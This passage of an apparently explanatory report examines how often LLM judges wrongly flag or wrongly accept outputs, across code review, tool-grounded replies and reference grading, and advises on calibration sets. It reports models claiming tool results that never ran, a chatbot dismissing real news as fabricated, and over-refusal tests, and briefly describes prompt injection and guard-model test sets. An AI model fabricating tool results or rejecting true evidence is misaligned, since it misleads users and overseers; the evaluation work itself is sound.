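Larger models from the same families did better on those labels. Under the full prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Haiku rejected 18.6%. Asking for the explanation and fix raised the rate by 1.9 points for Opus and 7.8 for Haiku. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a similar advantage over Qwen 3.8 Flash. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, however. In Mahmud's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of correct modules, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8%.

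Farrag also gave the full prompt to a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.2 Astra, which had permission to run code. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it ran only its own corrected version of the program, so it didn't test whether the original had the fault it claimed. Access to a tool won't prevent false positives if the judge doesn't use it on the work being judged.

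The full prompt also produces fixes, which the error rates don't measure. When the newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the task's tests. For 100 submissions of which 10 are buggy, Farrag estimates that the full prompt adds two false positives and supplies about nine working repairs. That could be a good trade for a developer who reads the reviews, but software that uses only the verdict gets the two false positives without using the repairs.

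### Judges that agreed with bad feedback

Other LLM judges accept too much. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied LLM-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Fourteen LLMs judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the LLMs that wrote feedback, and labelling the comments from five of those six took more than 200 hours. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, because they gave incorrect advice or referred to code that the student hadn't written.

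Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments, a false-positive rate below 4%, but their catch rate on the invalid ones was below 25%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

Even so, many of the flags were probably wrong. Among 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, a judge with a 4% false-positive rate and a 25% catch rate would catch about 19 of the invalid comments and flag 37 of the 925 valid ones. About two thirds of its flags would be false, even though the judge is far too lenient. A support team that saw only the flags could easily conclude that the judge was too strict and make it even more lenient.

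Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with a catch rate of 53.5% and a false-positive rate of 16.2%. But it was probably no better at telling the comments apart, since its d' is 1.07 and the judge in the example above has a d' of 1.08. The two judges differ in their criterion, which is 0.45 for Gemini and 1.21 for the other.

These judges also had to list the student's mistakes, compare the code with a corrected version and analyse each comment before classifying it, so asking for analysis doesn't always make a judge strict. The prompt attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, and its worked example showed a valid comment. Both details might have encouraged agreement, but Jain and colleagues didn't test them separately.

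#### Correcting the total

Jain and colleagues wanted to know the share of each generator's comments that was valid, which lenient judges overstate. They first tried voting. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. A "minority veto", which flags a comment if at least four judges flag it, caught 30.9% and wrongly flagged 4.5% of valid comments.

Their more accurate method estimates the judges' errors and corrects for them. If v is the true share of valid comments, then:

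share passed = v × (1 − false-positive rate) + (1 − v) × miss rate

Suppose that 90% of a generator's comments are valid and that the judge, as above, passes 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. It will pass 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.75, or 93.9%, of all comments. Someone who knows the judge's two error rates can solve the equation for v, the share of comments that are valid, and recover the 90%. But because the two pass rates are so close, an error of one percentage point in the share passed moves the estimate of v by almost five points.

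Jain and colleagues therefore combined the results of 14 models, each of which judged the comments of all 14 generators, which gave 196 shares. They then searched for the 14 values of v and the 28 error rates that best fitted those shares, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. Without human labels, the largest error in v averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five generators, it averaged 1.2 points, though only one labelled generator was left to predict in each of those tests.

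The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one generator to the next. It also corrects only the total number of invalid comments and can't identify which ones are invalid, so it is useful for comparing generators but not for deciding whether a product should send a particular reply.

### Plausible answers and missing support

A milder version of the same leniency appeared with human-rights questions. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and collected answers from four LLMs. Experts labelled the answers as aligned with the declaration, partly aligned or misaligned. The misaligned answers seldom rejected a right openly, and more often justified a violation on reasonable-sounding grounds such as efficiency or public safety.

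Four LLM judges then classified answers as aligned or misaligned, without giving reasons. The rates below are calculated from the published counts for a prompt that named the declaration's main principles. The last column covers 711 partly aligned answers, for which neither verdict is clearly right.

| Judge | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Partly aligned answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% | 62% |
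| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 18% | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7% | 21% | 47% |
| Fanar C-2-27B | 1% | 74% | 9% |

Raad and colleagues report that Grok, Gemini and Fanar had higher miss rates than false positive rates under every prompt. They describe this as more misses than false positives, which isn't true of all the counts. With a shorter prompt, Gemini had 224 false positives and 189 misses, because the test contained about twice as many aligned answers as misaligned ones. Fanar's figures are incomplete because its safety filter refused to judge some answers, and it refused misaligned ones most often.

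Raad and colleagues calculate an Alignment Leniency Score by taking the share of partly aligned answers that a judge passes and subtracting the share it flags. Scores ranged from −24.6 for GPT-4o-mini to +81.6 for Fanar. Adding four worked examples to the prompt changed every score but not the order of the judges. Raad and colleagues conclude that the threshold depends on the model, not on the wording of the prompt. Their data support this only for the order of four judges on one task, and Jin and Chen's results show that a different prompt can greatly change how strict a single judge is.

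Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether LLM judges notice when a legal citation doesn't support a claim. Their dataset contains 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. An LLM wrote claims that the decisions supported, then wrote altered versions that the decisions either contradicted or didn't address. Seven LLMs received the full decision with each claim. Together they accepted 97.8% of the supported claims, but also 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of those that the decision didn't address.

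The LLM judges sometimes filled gaps from their own knowledge where an NLI checker would label the claim "left open". In one case, a claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, but the decision cited only the relevant section number of the traffic law. Judges with knowledge of the law accepted the claim, which was true. Demir and Canbaz counted this as an error because the decision didn't contain the description, though someone checking for false statements might want that claim to pass.

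Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7% of the unaddressed claims, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8%. Invented references to other cases were the hardest to catch, and Llama detected only 24% of them.

### A repair earlier in the conversation

Jin and Chen's judges became stricter when the prompt asked for a repair, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that judges became more lenient after completing one. In their experiment, three models checked mathematical solutions. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. In the control runs, it contained an exchange of equal length in which the model restated a problem in its own words. The request to check the new solution was the same in both.

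The three models flagged 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of correct solutions when there was no earlier exchange. The earlier check and repair lowered the false-positive rate by 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 percentage points compared with the control. The rate fell by 2.8 to 11.5 points for all three models under all five wordings of the task.

The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, while no change in discrimination (d') was statistically reliable. The test for d' was only half as sensitive, so it could have missed a small improvement. Catch rates also fell, by 0.3 to 1.6 points under the main wording compared with runs with no earlier exchange. Most of the false flags that the researchers read were plainly wrong, so the greater leniency probably helped here, but it could do harm with a judge that already misses too much.

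An earlier exchange containing a real error and its repair lowered Ministral's false-positive rate by about five points more than an ordinary exchange did. The other two models showed no consistent difference.

Letting the two Qwen models reason before answering had a much larger effect, reducing their false-positive rates to about 6%. The earlier exchange still lowered the rate by a similar proportion. The general finding may not extend to every model, because the researchers excluded two Gemma models whose false-positive rates hardly responded to changes in framing. One of these flagged slightly more after an earlier repair.

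In a product, one long conversation may contain many rounds of checking and repair. A false-positive rate measured in fresh conversations could then overstate how often the judge flags correct text in later rounds.

### The same model can err in both directions

The evidence in the prompt can change whether a judge flags too much or accepts too much. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked LLMs to review patches that coding agents had written for real software projects. Many faulty patches left out something the task required, and a reviewer who sees only the changed lines can easily overlook an omission. When GPT-4.1 saw only the patch, it caught 27% of faulty patches and rejected almost no good ones.

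The researchers then added a structured summary of the changes and requirements, with an unverified list of things that might be missing. GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. These percentages are rough because they come from only 32 patches, but a change of that size is unlikely to be chance.

Results from the projects' official tests improved both error rates for five of six judges on 122 further patches, and two judges classified every patch correctly. A relevant test result separates good work from bad, whereas an unverified suspicion gives a judge a reason to flag both. Guo and colleagues point out that such tests are not available when an agent does new work. With their automatic substitute, which used generated tests and code analysis, the judge still rejected about two thirds of the acceptable patches.

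Comparing studies that used the same model shows how little its name reveals:

| Judge | Task and evidence | False-positive rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Hardware module with its specification | 59% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | Software patch alone | About 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | Software patch with unchecked list of possible faults | 86% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hardware module with its specification | 41% | 74% |
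| Llama 3.3 70B | Legal claim with the full decision | 11% | 81% |

GPT-4o also rejected too much on one task and accepted too much on another. Under the full prompt, it rejected most of Jin and Chen's correct programs and caught nearly every bug. On programming feedback, it was one of 14 judges, none of which caught more than 53.5% of the invalid comments.

Judges over-flagged most often when they had to decide whether code worked in every case, gave their verdict before their reasons, were asked for repairs, or were given a list of unverified problems. They accepted too much when the fault was an omission, when a bad answer sounded reasonable, or when they relied on their own knowledge for support that the source lacked. The studies behind these patterns differ in many other ways, and the choice of model also matters, since results varied widely among Mahmud's twelve reviewers.

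A team therefore can't infer from a published result, even one for the same model, whether its own judge flags too much or too little. It has to measure both error rates with the prompt, evidence and conversation history that the judge will have in the product. If the team assumes over-flagging and relaxes a judge that already passes three quarters of the bad replies, even more of them will reach customers.

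## Why judges mark tool-verified statements as fabricated

Tool-verified statements attract false positives because their support is in a record that the judge may not have, or may not use. At least four different problems can lead a judge to call the billing assistant's correct $142.10 fabricated. The details in this table are invented:

| Problem | What happens in the billing example | The judge's objection |
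|---|---|---|
| The judge never receives the tool output | The prompt contains the reply and the handbook, but not the account record | "Nothing supports this figure." |
| The output arrives cut short or without labels | The software drops the end of the record, where the balance is, or passes on the amounts without their field names | "The record shows no such balance." |
| The rubric treats every addition as invented | The instructions say that any amount missing from a reference answer is fabricated | "The reference answer doesn't mention $142.10." |
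| The judge relies on outdated knowledge | The record and the reply give the due date as 14 March 2027, and the judge's training data ended in 2025 | "This date is in the distant future and must be an error." |

These problems can occur together, so fixing one may leave another. For example, adding the account record to the prompt may change nothing if the instructions say that only the reference answer counts.

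### The judge never receives the tool output

When an assistant's reply states a balance, the wording can be the same whether the assistant looked the number up or invented it. A judge that reads only the reply and the handbook has identical input in both cases, so it can't flag the invented figure and pass the real one. For such pairs d', which measures how well the judge separates the two cases, is zero, and moving the decision criterion only changes whether the judge flags both or passes both.

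Models sometimes report results from tools that never ran, so a judge can be right to flag a claimed tool result. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search through stored answers for claims that a machine had run a calculation. The search found 26 candidates. Automated annotators judged ten of them to be fabricated, and two experts who compared the answers with the code and its real output confirmed all ten. The search looked for particular wordings, so it probably missed other cases.

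*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses the agent's logs to decide such cases. It counts a run as fabricated if the logs show no tool output but the final answer still reports a tool's action or result. Under that rule, only the log can show whether the billing reply is honest or fabricated, and the judge doesn't have the log.

Some evaluations leave out the full log by design. In *JustDiag!* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing the root causes of failures, the judges read exported summaries to make the results easier to reproduce. The paper warns that some competing methods may score low because they lack explicit documentation, so a low score doesn't prove that they could never give a plausible answer.

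A judge that can't see the tool log may also accept a fabricated claim. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent concluded that a page in a company's internal wiki had never been created. Its answer was fluent and cited a meeting and a named document, but the agent had never opened the one document that would have proved it wrong. Two LLM judges that read only the question and the answer scored it 0.90 and 0.85, while an automatic check of the tool log scored it 0.

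*AgentLTL* (2026) compares judges that see an agent's tool calls with judges that don't. It notes that a judge without the tool calls can be only as accurate as its own knowledge of the subject. When the agent ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, this judge's precision fell to between 9.5% and 11.5%. The paper appears to count correct answers as positives, so about nine in ten answers the judge accepted were wrong.

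The effect of missing tool output therefore depends on the judge's prompt. A judge asked whether the supplied documents support the reply will probably produce false positives, while one asked only whether the reply seems right will probably miss fabricated statements.

### The output arrives cut short

Even when a judge receives tool output, the software that builds its prompt may shorten that output. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 48,741 exchanges in which an assistant replies after using a tool. Each reply is labeled as correct or as one of four kinds of error. The detectors in the paper's main tests received the whole exchange, including the user's question, the tool calls, the tool output and the reply.

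The judges that labelled another set of 9,163 replies, written by small models, received less text. The software cut the user's question at 500 characters, and the tool output and the reply at 2,500 each. The prompt defined a hallucination as any factual content that the tool output doesn't support. So if a tool returned 4,000 characters and the reply used a figure from the end, a judge that followed the instructions would label a correct figure as a hallucination. GPT-4o reviewed the replies that both judges had flagged, but under the same limits, so it couldn't have corrected this error. Ivanov and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

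Ivanov and colleagues created hallucinations in other parts of the dataset by cutting values from tool output. In one example, a tool converts a printing colour into red, green and blue values and returns 184, 147 and 115. The assistant reports all three correctly. The researchers then deleted the red and blue values from the tool output but left them in the reply, which turned 184 and 115 into hallucinations.

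The researchers also did the reverse, keeping some replies with unsupported additions word for word and adding the missing facts to the tool output, which made the same text correct. They did this because replies with unsupported additions tended to be longer than correct ones, so a detector could otherwise have learned to flag replies based on length alone.

These labels are right within the dataset, where the tool output shown is all that exists. But in a product, the assistant may have read the full record while the judge reads a shortened copy. Suppose the account record lists a year of payments before the current balance, and the software keeps only the beginning. The judge then sees an account record with no balance in it. This is arguably worse than seeing no record, because it looks like evidence that the assistant made the balance up.

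A judge can still be wrong when it sees the complete output. Given the whole exchange but no worked examples, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 had F1 scores of 76 to 77 for recognising correct replies. A small Qwen model trained on part of the dataset scored 98, probably in part because its training and test examples came from the same procedures. These scores don't give a false-positive rate.

### Unlabelled evidence and detailed accounts of the work

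A record can also be complete but not identify what it describes. If the judge receives "142.10", "96.40" and "15.00" without field names, it can match one number to the reply but can't determine whether that number is the balance, a past payment or another customer's bill.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such labels in the restaurant experiment described earlier. One of the 19 tasks asked for a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The judge saw four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation. One excerpt complained about an $80 meal for two. In half of the runs, each excerpt was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. The other runs omitted the names, so the judge couldn't tell which restaurant had served the $80 meal.

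The researchers also used four levels of work trace. The lowest level had no trace. A concise trace listed four steps, and a detailed one listed every criterion as satisfied. The most elaborate trace added a statement that the assistant had re-examined the criterion that the wrong recommendation violated. All of these traces were template text, not logs of work an assistant had done.

Five models judged a correct and a wrong recommendation for each task, under every combination of trace and labelling, three times each. That made 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were readable. Catch rates stayed near 100% at every level of trace, and 98% of the catches named the criterion that the recommendation had actually violated. So a confident trace didn't lead the judges to ignore evidence in front of them. The extra false positives described earlier came mostly from three of the five judges. Each cell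 below gives the false-positive rate with no trace, then with the most elaborate one:

| Judge | Evidence without labels | Evidence with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-m2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No reliable change |

The increases for the two Opus models were small enough to be due to chance, but both models wrongly rejected more than a fifth of the correct recommendations even when the evidence had no labels and there was no trace. The two models come from the same developer, and the five judges also differ in size and training, so the study can't show why the false-positive rates of these two rose less. Qwen's false-positive rate was slightly higher with the detailed trace (98%) than with the longer one that followed it, so length alone doesn't explain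 the effect on the other judges.

#### Reasons for the false positives

Chen and colleagues had two LLMs sort the judges' stated reasons for all 934 false positives, and two people checked a sample of 103. Without labels, the stated reason for about 60% of the false positives was that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt described. This reason never appeared when labels were present.

Total false positives fell less, from 592 to 342. In about half of the remaining ones, the judge rejected a recommendation because no review positively confirmed one of the criteria, treating an unproven claim as a wrong one. Going by the published percentages, this reason accounted for roughly 60 false positives without labels and 160 to 180 with them. Labels removed one objection, but in some cases the judge probably found another. The judges reported these reasons themselves, and the reasons may not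 reflect what caused the verdicts.

In the billing example, the same tendency might lead a judge to reject the reply even if the record is labelled, because the record contains no statement that the balance is up to date.

For some of the judges, low confidence could have been a warning that a rejection was wrong. Gemma's confidence averaged 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it rightly accepted one, and Opus 4.6 averaged 66 and 80. Qwen was almost equally confident either way, so sending its least confident rejections to a person would have caught few of its mistakes.

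#### What the extra false positives cost

Chen and colleagues also calculated how adding a detailed trace changes the number of errors when the evidence has no labels. They assumed 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, and weighted misses and false positives equally. Without a trace, the judges miss 7 of the wrong recommendations (1.4%) and reject 195 of the correct ones (39%), for a total of 202 errors. With the detailed trace, they miss none but reject 300 of the correct ones (60%). The trace is worth adding only if a miss is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false positive.

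Few products have a base rate of 50%. At the billing example's 10%, the same error rates would give 351 false positives and 1.4 misses without the trace, and 540 false positives and no misses with it. Including the trace would then be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 135 times as bad as a false positive.

All 19 tasks in the experiment were about restaurants, every wrong recommendation broke only one criterion, and the prompt always included the review that exposed the error. Chen and colleagues did not test cases where the evidence against a statement is hidden or incomplete, and there a convincing trace might well make a judge miss a false statement.

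### The rubric treats every addition as invented

In many tests, the judge compares the generator's text with a reference answer written in advance. A reference answer rarely contains everything a tool can return, so the rubric needs a rule for correct details that the reference omits.

*NEIGHBOR* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows how much that rule can matter. NEIGHBOR is an assistant that answers questions from residents of a district in a large East Asian city, on topics such as repairs and service charges. It uses official documents and the resident's own records. The researchers compared seven systems on 50 questions. Three were language models without tools, and four were assistants with access to documents, records or both.

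An independent expert and an LLM judge, MiniMax-M2.7, each scored all 350 answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Both saw the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, but not the passages or records that the tools had returned. The expert did not penalise reasonable additions that were consistent with the reference answer, but under the judge's rubric, a specific contact, address, clause or amount counted as fabricated if it was neither in the reference answer nor implied by the question.

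The judge's average scores were within 0.42 points of the expert's for the three models without tools, but 0.99 to 1.95 points below the expert's for the four assistants with tools. The largest gap was in "hallucination control", the score for avoiding invented facts, where the judge rated tool-based answers 2.29 points lower than the expert did.

For one question about a regional fee regulation, the reference answer gave no rates and referred to a separate pricing policy. All three versions of NEIGHBOR gave the same rates per square metre. The expert scored each answer 8 for hallucination control, while the judge scored them 2 or 3 and marked the rates as fabricated.

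The difference also changed which system came first. The expert preferred the full system, with documents and records (7.74), to the version with documents only (7.16). The judge preferred the documents-only version (6.04 against 5.80). A team that relied on the judge would have chosen the weaker assistant, even though the judge and the expert ranked the seven systems in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93).

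These results don't prove that the rates were right. The expert's rule gave the assistants the benefit of the doubt, and the agreement between the three versions is weak confirmation because they all run on the same fine-tuned model. The rubric also may not explain the whole gap. Hallucination control, which makes up a quarter of the total score, accounts for 0.57 of the 1.28-point average difference on tool-based answers. The judge also scored these answers about a point lower on both empathy and conciseness, which a rule about invented details doesn't obviously explain. Yang and colleagues compared a person using one rule with a model using another, so their study can't fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of who applied it.

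If the reference answer is "You can find your balance on your account page," a judge with this rubric would still have to mark the billing assistant's answer of $142.10 as fabricated.

### The judge relies on outdated knowledge

A judge may also disregard the right evidence, even when it is complete and labelled, because of something it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges for this by giving them deliberately false reference answers. The judges had to grade answers written to agree with those references, so the right verdict was always "correct".

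Some replacements were plausible and others were random. For a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the plausible replacement for Gianluigi Buffon was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The random one was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The table gives the share of matching answers that six of the judges failed to accept on one of the four datasets, NaturalQuestions-Open:

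| Judge | Original reference | Plausible replacement | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 28.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3% | 19.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 1.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.1% | 4.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The judges' stored knowledge seems to be the cause. When the false reference matched the answer the judge would have given, the judges graded almost as accurately as with the original reference. The researchers also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases where step-by-step reasoning had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge instead of the reference. In one, the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but GPT-4o's reasoning gave Shere Khan as the correct answer. An explicit instruction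 to grade only against the reference made GPT-4o more accurate but didn't solve the problem.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their results suggest that it is much less serious for reasoning models. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted nearly all of the matching answers. The test also measures whether a judge follows the evidence it receives, not how often it flags true statements. A judge that marks Bing Russell as a wrong answer does not follow its instructions, even though its verdict is factually correct about the book.

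Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found a milder version of the problem when they compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human annotators on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators and 0.90 between the annotators themselves. In one disagreement, the question was whether someone could treat a toothache at home, and the supplied correct answer was "Yes". The answer under review agreed, but it repeated advice from a misleading passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A company might want a safety judge to do that, but the task here was only to compare the answer with the one supplied.

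Sun and colleagues also asked a newer model, GPT-5.2, to answer questions using only a given passage. Its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage made implausible claims that contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with its knowledge. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more biased as judges, but this experiment tested GPT-5.2's ability to answer questions, not to judge answers, and GPT-5's results as a judge suggest the opposite.

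#### True recent facts that models called false

The effect in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' study was smallest for questions whose answers change quickly, possibly because training leaves models with weaker priors about such facts. A customer's balance is an extreme case because the judge learned nothing about it in training. Outdated knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain a flag on $142.10. It could more easily explain a flag on the year of the due date, a new tax rate or a payment plan that the company introduced after the judge was trained.

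In June 2025, for example, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported a false flag in a forum post titled *FALSE BUG*. Cursor's automatic code reviewer, BugBot, had flagged a change that updated the name of an Anthropic model to Claude Sonnet 4. It warned that the name was invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist, and that the program would fail. The model did exist, and the user suspected that BugBot ran on an older model and that its prompt didn't include the date.

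Chatbots have made similar mistakes. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3, trained on data through 2024, rejected the researcher Andrej Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025 until it had access to current information. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, it dismissed them as fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the same model, when asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events, treated it as fiction in its reasoning.

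Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* describes a Wired test of how chatbots handled breaking news. Hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT answered that the capture hadn't happened.

These reports show that the error occurs, but not how often. Only BugBot was checking someone else's work. *RealFactBench* (2025) measured GPT-4o's accuracy as a fact-checker at 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on claims from 2025. The drop could come from flagging more true claims, accepting more false ones, or both.

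### Matching the tool doesn't make a statement true

Some flags on tool-verified statements are correct. If the customer paid her bill this morning and the database updates overnight, $142.10 matches the record but is wrong. A judge with access to the payment system would be right to flag it, but would miss the error if it deferred to the database.

A reply can also say more than the tool output supports. "Your balance is $142.10, so you won't be charged a late fee" gives the correct balance but adds a promise that isn't in the database. Such additions seem to be common. The judges found errors in 2,155 of the small-model replies that Ivanov and colleagues examined. Only 14% of these contradicted the tool output. Another 30% added unsupported information, 23% referred to something that none of the assistant's tools could do, such as making a booking, and 33% left out something the user needed.

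The shares are approximate because these judges read shortened text. A cut in the tool output can make a supported detail look like an addition, and a cut in the reply can make the reply look incomplete. But if the shares are roughly right, a check that passes every reply whose figures match the tool output would let many faulty replies through. For the billing assistant, the database record can confirm the amount and the due date, but the promise about the late fee needs a separate check against the handbook and the customer's payment history.

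## Building a calibration set of known-safe and known-bad items

To measure how often its judge is wrong, the billing company needs a calibration set, which is a fixed collection of messages whose right verdicts it already knows. Each item, called a fixture, consists of a text, the evidence for judging it and the right verdict. The more precisely the company wants to measure the judge's false-positive rate and catch rate, the more fixtures it needs, but even a very large set will give misleading rates if its labels are wrong or its items are all easy.

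### Write down the rule

The right verdict depends on the rule that the judge is supposed to enforce, so the company should write the rule before it collects any items. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compare two rules that are easy to confuse. Under a support rule, the judge flags an answer if the reference answer fails to support any claim in it. Under a correctness rule, the judge flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that is false. The two rules give different verdicts on one kind of answer:

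| Answer | Support rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer and nothing else | Pass | Pass |
| Right answer with a false detail added | Flag | Flag |
| Wrong answer | Flag | Flag |
| Right answer with a true detail that the reference omits | Flag | Pass |

The researchers had a person label 900 LLM answers to general-knowledge questions under the correctness rule, using outside sources where the reference didn't settle the matter. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.81). Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers. For most combinations of judge and generator, the judge's labels matched the human labels better when its prompt stated the correctness rule than when it stated the support rule, and false positives made up a smaller share of the remaining errors.

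Valjakka and colleagues don't object to the support rule in general, which is often the right one for summaries and for answers drawn from documents. It also suits the billing assistant, with some additions:

> Flag a reply if it states an amount, date, fee or promise that the account record or handbook contradicts, or that neither supports. A figure that follows from them by arithmetic is supported. A rounded amount is acceptable if the reply presents it as approximate. Greetings and apologies need no support.

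The last three sentences settle cases that two careful people might label differently. For example, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a disputed item that involves rounding, where the document gives 1000.3 and the statement under review gives 1000.

### Choose a source of truth that does not depend on the judge

If the judge or a similar model labels the items, the test measures agreement between models that may share the same mistakes. Some labels can instead be checked against direct evidence. A tool's recorded output can show which balance the assistant looked up, running tests can show whether a program works, and an official register can show whether a regulation is in force. For other questions, the company needs two people to label the same items and a third to resolve disagreements.

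Human labels need checking as well. Seo and colleagues ran four LLMs on 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and kept the items where a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three further LLM checks accepted. Two people then examined each of the 344 remaining items. They found that 159 were ambiguous, 117 were mislabelled, and the model was wrong in only 68. The filter selected for well-argued disagreements, so these proportions don't apply to every disagreement between a model and a label. It also couldn't find a wrong label that all four models accepted. But people had to examine only a fifth of the items, at about four minutes each.

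Wrong labels inflated the false-positive rates in Farrag's code-review study, and they can do the same for summaries. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used an LLM to suggest missed errors in a set of labelled summaries, and people checked the suggestions. Of 500 summaries labelled consistent with their sources, 128 contained errors. A judge that correctly flagged only those 128 would seem to have a false-positive rate of 26%.

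An answer key written by a model can be too unreliable to use. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) first built a test from Indian rooftop solar regulations. An AI system worked out which clauses had replaced which and drafted the labels. People who reviewed the key reached a different outcome on 18 of 60 cases and accepted only 57% of the "correct" answers they checked. The paper draws no conclusions from that test. Its main test uses internet standards, whose publisher keeps a record of which standards have replaced which.

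### Collect ordinary and difficult safe items

Most of the safe items should come from a random sample of real messages, because only a random sample shows how often customers encounter false positives. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) likewise recommends checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample. The sample has to include messages that the judge passed, because if the company collected only flagged messages, every safe item in the set would be a false positive.

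An ordinary sample may contain few of the messages most likely to confuse the judge. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary harmless text may look strong while blocking realistic harmless requests. So the company should also write safe items that are hard to classify.

Known false positives are a good source of ideas for known-safe items. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports on an automatic detector of invented figures. In one category, six of the detector's seven false positives were correct figures that the generator had reformatted as currency. The billing assistant similarly turns "142.10" and "2027-03-14" in a database record into "$142.10" and "14 March".

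#### Harmless text with alarming words

Another way to make difficult safe items is to put alarming words in harmless text. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *XSTest*, a set of questions for finding chatbots that refuse harmless requests. They wrote 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word with a harmless meaning or target, such as killing a Python process. Others ask about video games, definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers varied the vocabulary and sentence structure within each type so that one troublesome word couldn't dominate the result.

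A chatbot that answered everything would do perfectly on those 250 safe questions, so the researchers also wrote 200 unsafe ones by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. There are fewer unsafe questions because, for the types about discrimination and privacy, one unsafe question serves as the contrast to two safe ones.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, used word counts to choose the alarming words. Their test set, NotInject, is for guard models that look for prompt injection, an attack in which someone slips instructions into a text to take control of the model reading it. They built the set in four steps:

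1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests. For each word, they subtracted its rank among attacks from its rank among ordinary requests. A word ranked 40th among attacks and 3,000th among ordinary requests (invented numbers) would score 2,960, which marks it as typical of attacks.
2. An LLM removed unsuitable words from the list of candidates. Three people with security expertise scored the rest, and the researchers kept 113 words, such as "ignore".
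3. The LLM wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of these words each, 113 with two and 113 with three, for a total of 339.
4. The LLM checked the sentences for anything that could work as an attack, and people reviewed them all.

Every flag on NotInject is a false positive, and its three groups show whether flags increase with the number of alarming words. But NotInject contains no attacks, so it has to be paired with a set that contains them. Guard models that do well on one set may do poorly on the other.

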